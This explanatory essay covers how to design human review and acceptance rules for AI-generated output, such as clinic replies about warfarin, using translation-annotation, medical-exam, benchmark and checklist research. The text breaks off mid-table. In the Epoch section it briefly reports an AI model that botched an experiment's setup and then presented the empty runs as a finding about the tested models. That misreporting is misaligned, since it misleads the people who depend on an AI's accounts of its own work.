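Translation researchers often have reviewers highlight errors. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a reviewer reads the source and the translation and highlights each error. An error is minor if it leaves the core message intact, as awkward phrasing does, and major if it confuses or misrepresents the meaning. An omission leaves no words to highlight, so the reviewer highlights a "missing" tag instead. The reviewer then scores the translation from 0 to 100.

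A final score from the reviewer is useful even though a formula could calculate one from the marks. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), who introduced the method in *Error Span Annotation*, tested a formula that subtracted five points for each major error and one for each minor error. Its results matched a separate expert review less well than the reviewers' own scores did, partly because a formula like this penalises long texts and one mistake can need two marks. Reviewers who have just marked the errors can take this into account.

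Marks show whoever has to fix the text where the trouble is, but the absence of a mark is poor evidence that a passage is sound. Kocmi and colleagues replaced parts of some translations with random words, and reviewers highlighted only 56% of these planted errors. The same reviewers gave the damaged version a lower score in 86% of cases, so many had noticed a problem without marking it. Reviewers who also had to assign each error to a category marked 76% of the planted errors, but they were specialists in that more detailed method, so the difference may be due to the reviewers rather than the method. They took 49 seconds per passage, compared with 34 for the first group.

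Reviewers also miss errors they can recognise. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), professional translators rechecked translations they had already marked for errors. They kept more than 80% of their marks unchanged and added new ones equal to 30% of the original number in one language pair and 41% in the other. Different translators often marked different text, and the overlap between two translators was only 0.31 to 0.35 on a measure where 1 means identical marks.

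Skill and time seem to matter at least as much as the method. Reviewers in an earlier public evaluation spent a median of 34 seconds and marked an average of 0.65 errors per passage. When Popov and colleagues gave the same kind of task to their own staff, they spent about two and a half minutes and marked 3.34 errors. Professional translators using a more detailed method spent over six minutes and marked 4.66. The professionals found 90% of the errors that the original reviewers had marked, while the original reviewers had found only 21% of the errors that the professionals marked. Because each group had different people, the study can't separate the effect of skill from that of time or method.

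This is a reason for the clinic not to treat an unmarked draft as approved. A nurse who skims a draft and highlights nothing leaves the same record as one who checks every line and finds nothing to highlight. A yes-or-no question about the ibuprofen warning at least requires an answer, and the copied sentence shows that the nurse found the warning.

### Scale points and side-by-side comparison

A numerical scale works only if reviewers use the numbers in the same way. Zouhar and colleagues started with a free slider that had brief labels at four points. They replaced it with a scale that moved in steps of 5 and described five bands of scores. For example, 65 to 80 meant that a translation was mostly natural and needed only light proofreading. The average gap between two reviewers' scores fell from 15.9 points to 13.4, although each passage took about 11% longer to review. They also rewrote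 the guidelines and added a tutorial, so the descriptions may not be the only reason the gap narrowed.

Extra points on a rating scale are worth having only if somebody will use them. Bologna and colleagues collected ratings on five levels, then reduced them to three because the finer distinctions added variation without adding value. If the clinic is deciding whether to send a draft, it has no use for the difference between a 3 and a 4.

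Comparisons avoid some of this difficulty, because reviewers don't have to agree on what a 4 means. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025), the same professional translators reviewed the same texts in three ways. The table gives the translators' agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) on which of two translations was better, or whether they were equal.

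| Task | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Mark errors in one translation at a time | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Mark errors in two translations side by side | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Only choose the better of two | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Choosing the better of two translations without marking errors cost about a third less than marking errors in one translation at a time, and agreement was slightly higher. Marking errors side by side gave the highest agreement, especially for German. It also made reviewers more consistent. When two translations shared an error, reviewers working side by side marked it the same way in both 68% of the time for Chinese and 79% for German, compared with 27% and 45% for reviewers working on one translation at a time. Agreement was still low by the usual thresholds, partly because Song and colleagues deliberately paired translations of similar quality.

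Zouhar and colleagues also tried showing several translations at once, with a score for each. With three on the screen, reviewers spent 54 seconds on each passage instead of 78, and the gap between reviewers fell from 20 points to 17. But they marked fewer errors, 1.5 per passage instead of 1.9. The researchers recommend three at a time, which makes sense when the goal is to rank systems. A team that needs to catch every error should first check whether reviewers are faster because they miss errors.

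### Checklists and global ratings in medical exams

Medical schools have debated a similar choice for decades. In many practical exams, an examiner watches a trainee perform a task, such as stitching a wound. With a checklist, which is more analytic, the examiner ticks off the steps the trainee performed. With a global rating scale, which is more holistic, the examiner rates a few broad qualities, such as technique or overall performance.

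Checklists and global ratings were about equally reliable between examiners in a systematic review of research up to February 2013, although many people had expected checklists to be more reliable because they leave less to opinion. The review found 45 studies that had used both formats in simulated tasks, about half of them in surgery. Reliability between examiners was 0.78 for global ratings and 0.81 for checklists, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost completely. The two formats also gave similar results, with a correlation of 0.76. Global ratings were more consistent from one exam task to the next (0.80 against 0.69), although those ranges also overlapped.

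The best evidence that an overall rating can be as reliable as a checklist comes from Regehr, MacRae and colleagues (1998). They found that experts' overall ratings were more reliable across tasks than checklists, and that filling in a checklist as well did not improve the overall rating. The reliability of an overall rating depends on who gives it. An expert already knows which steps matter and can give credit for a sensible departure from the list.

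Reliable scores are of little use if examiners are rating the wrong thing, such as a trainee's confidence. *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* compared exam scores from 142 trainees with a separate written test of knowledge. The global rating correlated modestly with the test (0.27), while the checklist's correlation (0.14) was too small to distinguish from zero. The checklist was also the least reliable of the three formats in that exam. The correlations also favor global ratings, but only weakly, because knowledge is only part of practical skill.

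A more recent experiment shows how a consistency figure can make holistic judgement look better than it is. Schneider, Stricker and colleagues (2026), in *Abdominal ultrasound performance assessment*, had two examiners simultaneously watch each of 80 students. One used a scale with detailed descriptions for each task, and the other used one with brief general prompts. Both scales covered the same five areas, and the scores for those areas agreed with one another more closely on the general scale (0.80 against 0.70).

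That could mean the general scale measured skill more cleanly. But an examiner who forms a good impression and gives high marks for everything would also produce consistent scores. Schneider and colleagues therefore estimated how much of the variation in scores came from real differences between students. The general scale still did better, but only slightly (0.53 against 0.47). Only one examiner used each scale for a given student, so the study doesn't show whether two examiners with the same scale would have agreed.

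According to *Competence by Design*, some examining bodies have moved their practical exams for medical specialists from checklists to global ratings, which reward thoughtful answers over complete ones. Wood and Pugh (2019) advise choosing between the two formats based on the exam's purpose, not on a belief that one better captures growing expertise.

The results apply only partly to AI output. An exam adds up several tasks to judge a person, so one misjudged task may not matter much, but the clinic has to judge each draft correctly. Completeness may also be a poor sign of a surgeon's expertise, but the clinic needs its safety warnings to be complete. The results do support asking for an experienced pharmacist's overall judgement in the instructions, though not a new nurse's.

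### Units and scales for the warfarin review

The clinic's four criteria are all about whether the draft contains something. A nurse can answer "yes" after finding one sentence but "no" only after reading everything, so the unit of judgment has to be the whole draft. Judging each sentence separately would produce many meaningless failures, because most sentences in a good draft don't need to mention ibuprofen.

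None of the four criteria covers whether the rest of the draft is correct, which is how the naproxen suggestion and the excessive paracetamol dose got through. The clinic therefore adds a fifth criterion: "Every statement about a medicine or a dose is correct." Small units worked best for judging correctness, so the nurse checks each statement separately against the clinic's medicines reference and answers "correct", "incorrect" or "unsure". If the answer is "unsure", the draft goes to the pharmacist, so the nurse doesn't have to guess.

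| What the nurse judges | Unit | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Advice not to take ibuprofen | Whole draft | Yes or no, with the sentence copied |
| 2. The reason, a higher chance of bleeding | Whole draft | Yes or no |
| 3. Paracetamol as the alternative | Whole draft | Yes or no |
| 4. A pharmacist or doctor for questions | Whole draft | Yes or no |
| 5. Statements about medicines and doses | Each statement | Correct, incorrect or unsure |
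| Anything else that could harm the patient | Whole draft | Yes or no; "yes" goes to the pharmacist |

The nurse has to judge each statement with the rest of the draft in view. "You can take two 500 mg tablets of paracetamol at a time" and "You can repeat the dose every four hours" may each look harmless, but together they allow twelve tablets a day. The general question about harm, which the clinic had already added, comes last because by then the nurse has read the draft closely.

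The clinic has one draft and must decide whether to send it, so a side-by-side comparison would not help. If the clinic later had to choose between two AI systems, its pharmacists could compare the systems' drafts in pairs, but each draft would still need its own review before going to a patient.

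## Turning findings into accept or reject

A nurse who has finished the warfarin checklist has answers on five criteria and perhaps a worry about harm, but the clinic needs a single decision. The acceptance rule turns the answers into a decision to accept or reject, and different rules can produce opposite decisions from the same answers.

### Blockers, weighted scores and combined rules

The strictest rule makes every criterion a blocker, so one failure is enough to reject the draft. Under a weighted score, each criterion is worth some points, and a draft passes if its total reaches a threshold. A combined rule has a few blockers and a score for the other criteria.

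The clinic originally used a combined rule in which only criterion 1 was a blocker. Criterion 5, which requires correct statements about medicines and doses, should also be a blocker, because a wrong dose can hurt the patient even if the rest of the draft is good.

To compare the rules, suppose the five criteria are worth 40, 15, 15, 10 and 20 points, and a draft needs 70 to pass.

| Fault in the draft | Every criterion a blocker | Score of at least 70 | 1 and 5 blockers, at most one other failure |
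|---|---|---|---|
| Names nobody to ask (4) | Reject | Accept (90) | Accept |
| Recommends naproxen (5) | Reject | Accept (80) | Reject |
| Gives no reason and names nobody to ask (2, 4) | Reject | Accept (75) | Reject |
| Does not advise against ibuprofen (1) | Reject | Reject (60) | Reject |

The weighted score lets good features make up for bad ones, which is how the naproxen draft passes. A criterion can still act as a hidden blocker if it carries enough points. Here a draft can lose at most 30 points and still pass, so failing criterion 1, worth 40, always leads to rejection. But if somebody later lowered the threshold to 60, a draft that failed only criterion 1 would pass, even though nobody had decided to allow that. It is safer to label such a criterion explicitly as a blocker.

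Reviewers can also mistake a high score for a sign that work is nearly acceptable. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI models on work that staff at the research group Epoch AI do themselves, such as designing graphics and planning research. The test covered six models and 11 tasks, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The two best models met 65% of the rubric items on average, yet Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task.

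The points may have come mostly from the easier items. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to answer that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented those failures as a finding about the models. No number of points for other parts of the work should make up for that. Newer models also fell short of Epoch's standard for employees in a follow-up by Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

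### FrontierCode as a worked design

FrontierCode, a coding benchmark from Cognition, combines pass/fail criteria with a weighted score. For the first version, more than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote the tasks and the criteria for judging them, spending over 40 hours on each task. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing FrontierCode* that each criterion is either a blocker, meaning that a maintainer would stop a change that failed it during review, or a non-blocker, such as readability. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted total of the criteria it meets.

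The maintainers wrote the criteria, but tests and AI graders apply most of them, and scripts handle simpler checks such as which files changed. One check runs the AI's own tests on the original, broken code. The tests must fail there, because a test that passes on broken code can't detect the fault. AI graders judge qualities that are hard to test, such as whether code follows the project's conventions.

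Code that works can still have a blocker. One task asked for a single function to print all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and sent the other lines directly to the error output. Users would have seen the same text, but a later change to the function could have split the warning in two. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the solution scored zero. The clinic can similarly ask its pharmacists about each criterion, "Would you refuse to send a draft for this fault alone?"

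Lu and colleagues also had each author test the rubric in two ways. The author first played a lazy or dishonest programmer and tried to pass with deliberately bad work, which exposes false accepts. Then the author wrote a valid solution that differed from the expected one. If it failed, the rubric was too rigid and would cause false rejects. Cognition's coding agent, Devin, looked for further loopholes.

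The clinic could test its criteria the same way in an afternoon. A pharmacist trying to pass with bad work might write, "The official advice is not to take ibuprofen with warfarin unless a doctor has agreed, but plenty of people take one for a sore knee." The draft contains the required advice and may contain no false statement, but it encourages the patient to ignore the warning. Criterion 1 therefore needs another line: "Answer no if the draft suggests that the patient may ignore the advice." The pharmacist could then try to fail with good work by answering a patient who is allergic to paracetamol. A sound reply would not offer paracetamol, so it would fail criterion 3. The clinic would reject that reply if every criterion were a blocker, but accept it under the combined rule.

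FrontierCode had each author write four solutions meant to score at different points between 0 and 100%, to test whether the weights separate better work from worse. If a clumsy solution and an elegant one both score 90%, the weights need changing.

FrontierCode's average score doesn't show how often a model passes the blockers. A model that passes them on half the tasks and scores 90 on those averages 45, and so does a model that passes them on 60% of the tasks and scores 75 on those. A buyer who needs usable code would prefer the second model, but can't identify it from the average. Cognition also reports a pass rate, which would distinguish the two, but Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page charts only the score.

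According to Lu and colleagues, FrontierCode wrongly passes solutions 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark. Outsiders can't easily check this because the company has kept the tasks private to stop models from training on them. Epoch AI, which reviews benchmarks, rates version 1.1 "Not enough info".

In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced the current version, which has the same scoring rule but 43% more blockers. Many of the criteria are about thoroughness, meaning requirements that a competent programmer would infer without being told. For example, if a request mentions a bug in one place and the same bug exists in another, a thorough solution fixes both. The graders have these requirements in writing, but the AI does not. A clinic can likewise give its nurses far more detailed criteria than it gives the system that drafts the replies.

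Scores fell under the new version. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model at its launch, went from 54.6% on version 1.1 to 45.5%, and Kimi K3 from 44.2% to 17.7%. The new tasks also require larger changes to the code, so these figures don't show how much of the fall comes from the extra blockers.

### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

A suite of automated tests is a set of blockers, and METR's March 2026 study measured how much bad work gets past one. Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes from five models and three projects, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each change. Of the 296, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. On average, the models' solve rate was 35 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than when judged by the tests.

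METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68 because the maintainers had accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that had already been merged. For example, a model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted rate of 50%. The average gap after this adjustment was 24 points.

Dividing by 0.68 assumes that maintainers never accept a bad change. If they instead accept 68% of good changes and 10% of bad ones, an acceptance rate of 34% means that 0.68*q* + 0.10(1 − *q*) = 0.34, where *q* is the share of a model's changes that are good. This makes *q* 41%, not 50%. The adjustment is reasonable, but it may overstate the share of good changes.

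The other 31 changes, which covered 27 tasks, had failed the tests. The maintainers found a valid fix that the tests had wrongly rejected for only one task. Because the tests produced few false rejects but many false accepts, they are useful as a first filter but not reliable enough to make the final decision. In the clinic, a simple program could return any draft that never mentions ibuprofen, but a nurse would still have to read the rest.

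METR also tried a more lenient acceptance rule, under which a change passed if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to acceptable. About 85% of the human-written changes met that standard. The unadjusted gap between tests and maintainers narrowed from 35 points to 24, but after adjustment the models' scores were still about half of their test scores. So maintainers' fussiness over small details doesn't explain most of the gap.

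A maintainer who requests changes normally gets a revised version, but the AI models had no chance to revise. A rule with only two outcomes, accept or reject, treats a nearly finished draft and a useless one alike. Where revision takes little effort, "send back with the fault marked" is worth adding as a third outcome.

### How errors add up over blockers

Every blocker gives the reviewer another opportunity to reject a good output by mistake. If a reviewer wrongly fails each blocker with probability *e*, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that a good output survives *n* blockers is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The false-reject rate is therefore

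1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ

With ten blockers and a 3% error rate on each, it is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or 26%.

| Number of blockers | Good outputs rejected, at 3% error per blocker |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 6% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 46% |

With ten blockers, a reviewer who is right 97% of the time on each would reject about a quarter of the good work. To keep false rejects to 5%, the error rate on each blocker would have to be about 0.5%. These figures don't account for reviewers paying less attention when the list is longer.

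A reviewer's mistakes are rarely independent. A tired nurse may make three on one draft and none on the next nine, and a draft that fails three blockers by mistake is still only one false reject. With ten blockers, each failed by mistake on 3% of drafts, the false-reject rate is 3% if the mistakes always fall on the same drafts and 30% if no two fall on the same draft. Independent mistakes would give a rate of about 26%, close to the upper end.

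If all five of the clinic's criteria were blockers, nurses would wrongly reject 14% of the good drafts. Under the combined rule, nurses reject a draft only if it fails criterion 1 or 5, or at least two of the other three, and they would wrongly reject about 6%. Nearly all of those rejections come from the two blockers, because a nurse is very unlikely to wrongly fail a good draft on two of the other three criteria.

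Criterion 5 can cause more false rejects than this suggests, because it covers every statement about a medicine or dose. If a good draft has six such statements and the nurse has a 3% chance of wrongly failing each one, the draft has a 17% chance of wrongly failing this criterion. Letting nurses answer "unsure" helps, since some of these mistakes become questions for the pharmacist. Rechecking a failed blocker before rejecting the draft also helps, and takes little time if the nurse has recorded the sentence at fault.

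### Setting the threshold from costs

How sure should the clinic be that a draft is faulty before rejecting it? The answer depends on what each error costs. Let *p* be the probability that the draft is faulty, C_miss the cost of a false accept and C_reject the cost of a false reject. Accepting the draft has an expected cost of *p* × C_miss. Rejecting it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_reject, because rejection is a mistake only if the draft is sound. Rejecting is cheaper when

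*p* > C_reject / (C_reject + C_miss)

If both errors are equally bad, the clinic should reject drafts that are more likely faulty than not. If a false accept is 19 times as bad as a false reject, it should reject any draft with more than a 5% chance of being faulty, and if it is 99 times as bad, more than a 1% chance. For routine marketing copy, where a false reject might be three times as bad as a false accept, the threshold is 75%.

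The formula includes only the cost of mistakes, but rewriting a faulty draft also takes time. If every rejection costs C_reject, the threshold becomes C_reject / C_miss. When a false accept is 99 times as costly as a rejection, the threshold is still about 1%. When the two costs are equal, it rises to 100%, and there is no point in rejecting anything.

The clinic also needs an estimate of *p*. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 drafts are faulty, and a nurse rejects 70% of the faulty drafts and 10% of the sound ones. The nurse then rejects 70 faulty drafts and 90 sound ones, so a rejected draft has a 44% chance of being faulty. Of the 840 drafts the nurse accepts, 30 (3.6%) are faulty.

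With a threshold of 5%, the clinic should follow the nurse's verdict. With a threshold of 1%, a single clean review is not enough, because the remaining 3.6% risk is too high. With a threshold of 50%, the clinic should send even the drafts the nurse rejected, since most of them are sound. In that case, the review is a waste of time unless the nurse becomes more accurate.

These thresholds are rough because nobody knows how many minutes of nurses' time are worth spending to prevent a bleed. But even if a clinic doesn't choose a ratio, its acceptance rule implies one, which the clinic might reject if it were calculated.

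### Combining reviewers' verdicts

A second reviewer can reduce either kind of error, depending on how the clinic combines the verdicts. Suppose each reviewer catches 70% of faulty drafts and wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones, and their mistakes are independent.

If the clinic rejects a draft when either reviewer does, a faulty draft gets through only if both miss the fault. The chance of that is 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so the clinic catches 91% of faulty drafts. A sound draft passes only if both reviewers accept it, which has a 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% chance, so the clinic rejects 19% of sound ones. If it rejects a draft only when both reviewers do, it catches 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of faulty drafts and rejects 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of sound ones.

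A third reviewer can also settle cases where the first two disagree. The table compares the options for 1,000 drafts, 100 of them faulty.

| Rule | Faulty drafts caught | Sound drafts rejected | False accepts | False rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 70% | 10% | 30 | 90 |
| Either rejects | 91% | 19% | 9 | 171 |
| Both reject | 49% | 1% | 51 | 9 |
| Third reviewer settles splits | 78% | 3% | 22 | 25 |

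Rejecting a draft when either nurse rejects it, instead of only when both do, prevents 42 false accepts and adds 162 false rejects. This rule is better if a false accept is more than about 3.9 times as bad as a false reject. The clinic should choose it for the warfarin replies. Even then, 9 of the 738 drafts that both nurses accept (1.2%) are faulty, which is just above the strictest threshold considered earlier.

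Bringing in a third reviewer when the first two disagree leads to fewer errors of both kinds than using a single reviewer. The first two disagree on about 204 of the 1,000 drafts, so the clinic pays for 2.2 reviews per draft on average. This method suits work where the two kinds of error are about equally serious.

The clinic can save time by having one reviewer go after the other. If the clinic rejects a draft when either reviewer does, the second reviewer needs to see only the 840 drafts that the first accepted. If it rejects a draft only when both do, the second needs to see only the 160 that the first rejected. But the second reviewer will then know the first verdict and may defer to it.

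All of these figures depend on reviewers' errors being independent, which is optimistic for two nurses who share the same instructions and any gaps in them. At worst, the second nurse misses everything the first missed, and together they still catch only 70%. A pharmacist who looks for different faults may add more than a second nurse with the same checklist, even if the pharmacist is no more accurate overall.

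### Asking for facts or for a verdict

The clinic's nurses mostly report facts about a draft, and the acceptance rule determines whether it is accepted. The clinic could instead show them the rule and ask whether the draft breaks it. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging facts, judging norms* that these two methods give different results, although logically they should give the same one.

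The researchers invented a dress code, a school meal policy, a code for dogs in an apartment building and guidelines for online comments. Each banned anything with at least one of three features. A dog broke the building's code, for example, if it was large, poorly groomed or aggressive. Online workers in the United States and Canada judged 2,000 photographs or comments for each set of rules, and 20 people judged each one under each condition.

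One group answered yes or no for each of three features without seeing the rule, and the researchers counted a violation if the person answered yes to any of them. Another group read the rule, judged whether the item broke it, and then marked which features were present.

The factual questions produced more violations in all four settings, by an average of less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The two groups' answers differed by more than chance would explain for 37.8% of all meals, and for 63% of the meals on which people had disagreed most about the facts.

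Accumulated errors could explain part of this, since three questions give three chances for a mistaken yes. But they can't explain all of it, because people who had judged the violation also reported 11 of the study's 12 individual features less often.

Balagopalan and colleagues tested several other explanations. Telling the first group what the judgements were about, such as clothes for an office or school, did not remove the difference. Whether people gave the verdict before or after the facts had no significant effect, and neither did whether the question was about breaking the rule or complying with it.

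The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when their answer is a verdict. Calling a medium-sized dog "large" is at worst a wrong description, but ruling that it breaks the code could harm its owner. In terms of the cost formula, people who give verdicts may apply their own, higher threshold for finding a violation, while people who answer factual questions leave that choice to whoever writes the rule.

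Which method is right is open to dispute. Balagopalan and colleagues argue that a system meant to reproduce human judgement should learn from direct verdicts, because those are what it has to reproduce. They also point out that juries usually deliver a verdict without first reporting their findings of fact. On this view, the factual method is too harsh because it leaves out the leniency that people consider part of applying a rule fairly.

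That argument is strongest when the reviewer is judging a person. An AI-drafted reply has no interests to protect, and the patient bears the risk if a nurse gives it the benefit of the doubt. A clinic that has chosen a low threshold for rejection should not let individual nurses raise it on their own. The factual method is therefore better for the warfarin replies. A panel deciding whether to suspend someone's account has more reason to ask for a verdict directly.

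The experiment does not show that nurses would be lenient with drafts. They might be stricter, since they know a patient could be hurt. The researchers also chose items in which at least one feature was arguably present, so the difference would probably be smaller for ordinary material with a larger share of clear cases.

The factual method still needs a way to deal with verdicts that make no sense, such as rejecting a correct reply to a patient who stopped taking warfarin last year. The clinic can let nurses challenge the result without letting them overrule it:

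> Reject the draft if criterion 1 fails, if any statement under criterion 5 is incorrect, or if two or more of criteria 2, 3 and 4 fail. If you think a draft you would have to reject is sound, send it to the pharmacist instead. If none of these grounds for rejection applies, but you are unsure about a statement or think the draft could harm the patient, send it to the pharmacist. Accept all other drafts.

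### Accepting a batch from a sample

Sometimes there is too much output to review it all. Suppose the clinic has an AI system write 2,000 standard answers to common questions. A pharmacist could review a random sample of 50 and accept the whole batch if none is faulty. This is called acceptance sampling.

If 5% of the answers are faulty, the chance that all 50 in the sample are sound is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. So roughly one such batch in twelve would pass with 100 faulty answers in it. The calculation treats the draws as independent, which is accurate enough when the sample is a small part of the batch.

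| Share of faulty answers in the batch | Chance of passing, no fault allowed | Chance of passing, one fault allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61% | 91% |
| 2% | 36% | 74% |
| 5% | 8% | 28% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 3% |

Allowing one fault accepts more good batches but also more bad ones. Only a larger sample reduces both kinds of error. To have at most a 5% chance of passing a batch with 5% faults, the pharmacist must check 59 answers and find no faults. For a batch with 1% faults, the number is 299. The required sample depends heavily on the tolerable share of faults but little on the size of the batch.

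These figures assume the reviewer makes no mistakes. If the pharmacist catches only 70% of faulty answers, a batch with 5% faults passes 17% of the time instead of 8%. False rejects matter even more under a rule that allows no faults. A reviewer who wrongly fails 10% of sound answers would pass a flawless batch only 0.5% of the time, so someone has to confirm each reported fault before the clinic rejects the batch.

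Sampling makes sense when a few faulty answers are tolerable, or when faults tend to share a cause that would affect many answers. It is a poor way to catch a rare but dangerous error. If 2 of the 2,000 answers recommend ibuprofen to patients on warfarin, a random sample of 50 will miss both about 95% of the time. The clinic should have a pharmacist read every answer that mentions warfarin.

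## How checklist length affects rushing and error

The clinic's checklist has grown from four questions to six, and every bad draft that reaches a patient gives the clinic a reason to add another. Each new question covers one more kind of fault but leaves the nurse less time for the others. If the list gets too long, nurses will probably start to rush and catch fewer faults than they would with a shorter one.

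### Checklists and guidelines

The length of the checklist and the length of the guidelines affect the nurse's workload differently. The nurse answers every checklist question for each draft, but reads the guidelines beforehand and consults them again when a case is unclear. The full text of criterion 1 now runs to about 90 words, but it adds only one question to the checklist.

If a nurse reads the guidelines for ten minutes and then reviews 200 drafts, the reading averages 3 seconds per draft. An extra checklist question that takes 4 seconds to read adds more than 13 minutes over the same 200 drafts, plus the time needed to answer it. Rulings on rare cases therefore belong in the guidelines rather than the checklist. The detailed instructions that helped crowdworkers agree about hateful posts were guidelines for a single yes-or-no question, so that experiment doesn't support using a long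 checklist.

But people forget guidelines, and looking them up also takes time. If a ruling comes up in every third draft, the clinic should print a short reminder next to the question.

### An illustration of the trade-off

The following illustration uses invented numbers. A nurse has 120 seconds to review each draft and needs 4 seconds to read each question. There are 20 equally common kinds of fault, and each question covers one of them. If the nurse looks for one kind of fault for *t* seconds, the chance of catching it is 1 − e^(−*t*/20). The chance is 63% after 20 seconds and 86% after 40, so the second 20 seconds add much less than the first.

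With *n* questions, the nurse has *t* = 120/*n* − 4 seconds of looking for each, and the share of all faults caught is

(*n*/20) × (1 − e^(−*t*/20))

| Questions | Seconds of looking per question | Faults caught, of the kinds on the list | Faults caught, of all kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36 | 83% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 20 | 63% | 15.8% |
| 8 | 11 | 42% | 16.9% |
| 10 | 8 | 33% | 16.5% |
| 15 | 4 | 18% | 13.6% |
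| 20 | 2 | 10% | 9.5% |

Eight questions work best here, but any number from five to ten works nearly as well. With 20 questions, the nurse catches about 40% fewer faults than with 10. With 30, the nurse would spend the whole two minutes reading the list.

The best checklist is shorter when a few kinds of fault dominate. Suppose three kinds make up 60% of all faults and the other 17 share the rest equally. Reviewers using a list of those three catch 50% of all faults, compared with 25% for a list of ten and 9.5% for the full list of 20. The same arithmetic applies to harm if the three kinds are no more common than the others but cause 60% of it.

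More time makes a longer list worthwhile. With these numbers, the nurse catches the most faults by looking for about 11 seconds per question, however much time there is in total. Doubling the time to 240 seconds roughly doubles the best length, to 15 or 16 questions, which catch 34% of all faults. If the clinic adds 24 seconds for every question, a longer list always catches more, and all 20 questions catch 63% in eight minutes, so the clinic only has to decide whether it can spare that much time.

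Unlike in this illustration, one careful reading in a real review can reveal several kinds of fault at once, which favours longer lists. The illustration also assumes that the nurse keeps trying on every question, but people often don't, which favours shorter lists.

### Long lists in practice

The evidence on checklist length comes from fields other than the review of AI output. In the study with the widest range of lengths, Rousey and Sharma's *Is Less More When Using and Creating Checklists?*, only 20 people evaluated two websites, using checklists of 25 to 300 items. Each participant used two of the four checklists, and none had experience evaluating web pages. Participants missed usability problems with the shorter lists and abandoned the longer ones.

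The study shows the trade-off plainly, but it is described only in conference slides, which give no figures. The longer lists also had more specific questions, so length was not the only difference. Even the shortest list was four times as long as the clinic's.

Airline pilots can't openly abandon a checklist. Degani and Wiener, in *Cockpit Checklists*, watched 42 crews on 72 flights without telling them what the observations were for, and also interviewed 15 pilots. Some aircraft had as many as 76 items to check before the engines started, and many pilots complained of accidentally skipping items. Several pilots called out a group of items together, and their partners answered with a string of replies. On some night flights, a pilot took out the checklist card but didn't turn on a light to read it.

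Crews are supposed to set up the aircraft from memory, then use the list to check their work. Degani and Wiener found that when the list was long, crews tended to do both at once, so a forgotten step had only one chance of being caught. Their study was not meant to produce statistics and can't show how often this happened.

In *Designing a Better Error Trap*, Berman and Dismukes (2010) recorded 194 deviations from correct checklist use on 60 flights by three airlines, or about three per flight. In 43 cases, a pilot answered an item without effectively looking at it. One captain replied "Closed" to a question about the doors while looking down at his flight bag, although a cargo door was open. The first officer noticed, but crews caught only 18% of the deviations of all kinds that the observers recorded.

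Berman and Dismukes attribute checklist errors more to time pressure, interruptions and habit than to length, and they did not compare long lists with short ones. Their study still matters to anyone adding a question to a checklist, because even experienced people whose own lives depend on the answer sometimes tick the box without checking. Before Delta Air Lines Flight 1141 crashed on leaving Dallas-Fort Worth, one crew member called out "flaps" and another gave the expected reply less than a second later, although nobody had extended the flaps.

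### Satisficing in surveys

Survey researchers call answers like these satisficing. According to Krosnick's *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (1991), people sometimes give a merely satisfactory answer instead of the best one when a question needs a lot of thought. They may search memory only partly, or skip the search and pick something that looks reasonable. Satisficing is more likely when the task is hard or the person is less able or less motivated.

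Because most drafts are fine, "yes, the draft is fine" looks like a reasonable answer to a nurse. A nurse who satisfices will therefore accept some faulty drafts, and the record will look normal.

If length causes satisficing, answers should get worse towards the end of a questionnaire. Galesic and Bosnjak (2009), in *Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality*, tested this in a web survey by putting blocks of questions in random order, so that the same question came early for some people and late for others. Later answers were faster, shorter and more uniform. Fewer people started the survey when they were told it would take longer (75% for 10 minutes, 65% for 20 and 62% for 30).

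A larger experiment found no such harm from extra length. Hanson, Aizpurua and colleagues (2025), in *Surely Shorter is Better?*, randomly assigned 4,000 Austrian households to a questionnaire of either 274 or 182 questions. The short version had a slightly higher response rate, 38% against 34%. But of the 121 questions used to measure skipping, people left out an average of 3.4 in the long version and 3.2 in the short one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Answers to a set of 21 questions near the end varied about as much in both groups, although the long-version group had faced many more questions by then.

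The two results are compatible. Attention may drop early and then level off, in which case both Austrian groups were already past the drop. Hanson and colleagues also paid their participants, which may have kept them motivated. Neither study can show whether a list of 6 is better than one of 20, and opinion surveys contain no planted errors, so they can't measure how many a reviewer would miss. The effect of position carries over best to the clinic, where the last questions on a list may get less thought than the first.

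### Seven questions against 22 in code review

The experiment closest to reviewing AI output used code written by people. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 software developers to review a 160-line change with two security flaws. The code wrote users' passwords to an error log and protected passwords with MD5, a method that attackers can break. The researchers gave one group no special instructions and asked the other three to look for security problems. Two of those three groups also had a checklist with a question about each flaw. The longer checklist had 22 questions, some of which did not apply to the code, and the shorter one had only the seven that did.

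| Instructions | Developers | Found the logged password | Found the weak method |
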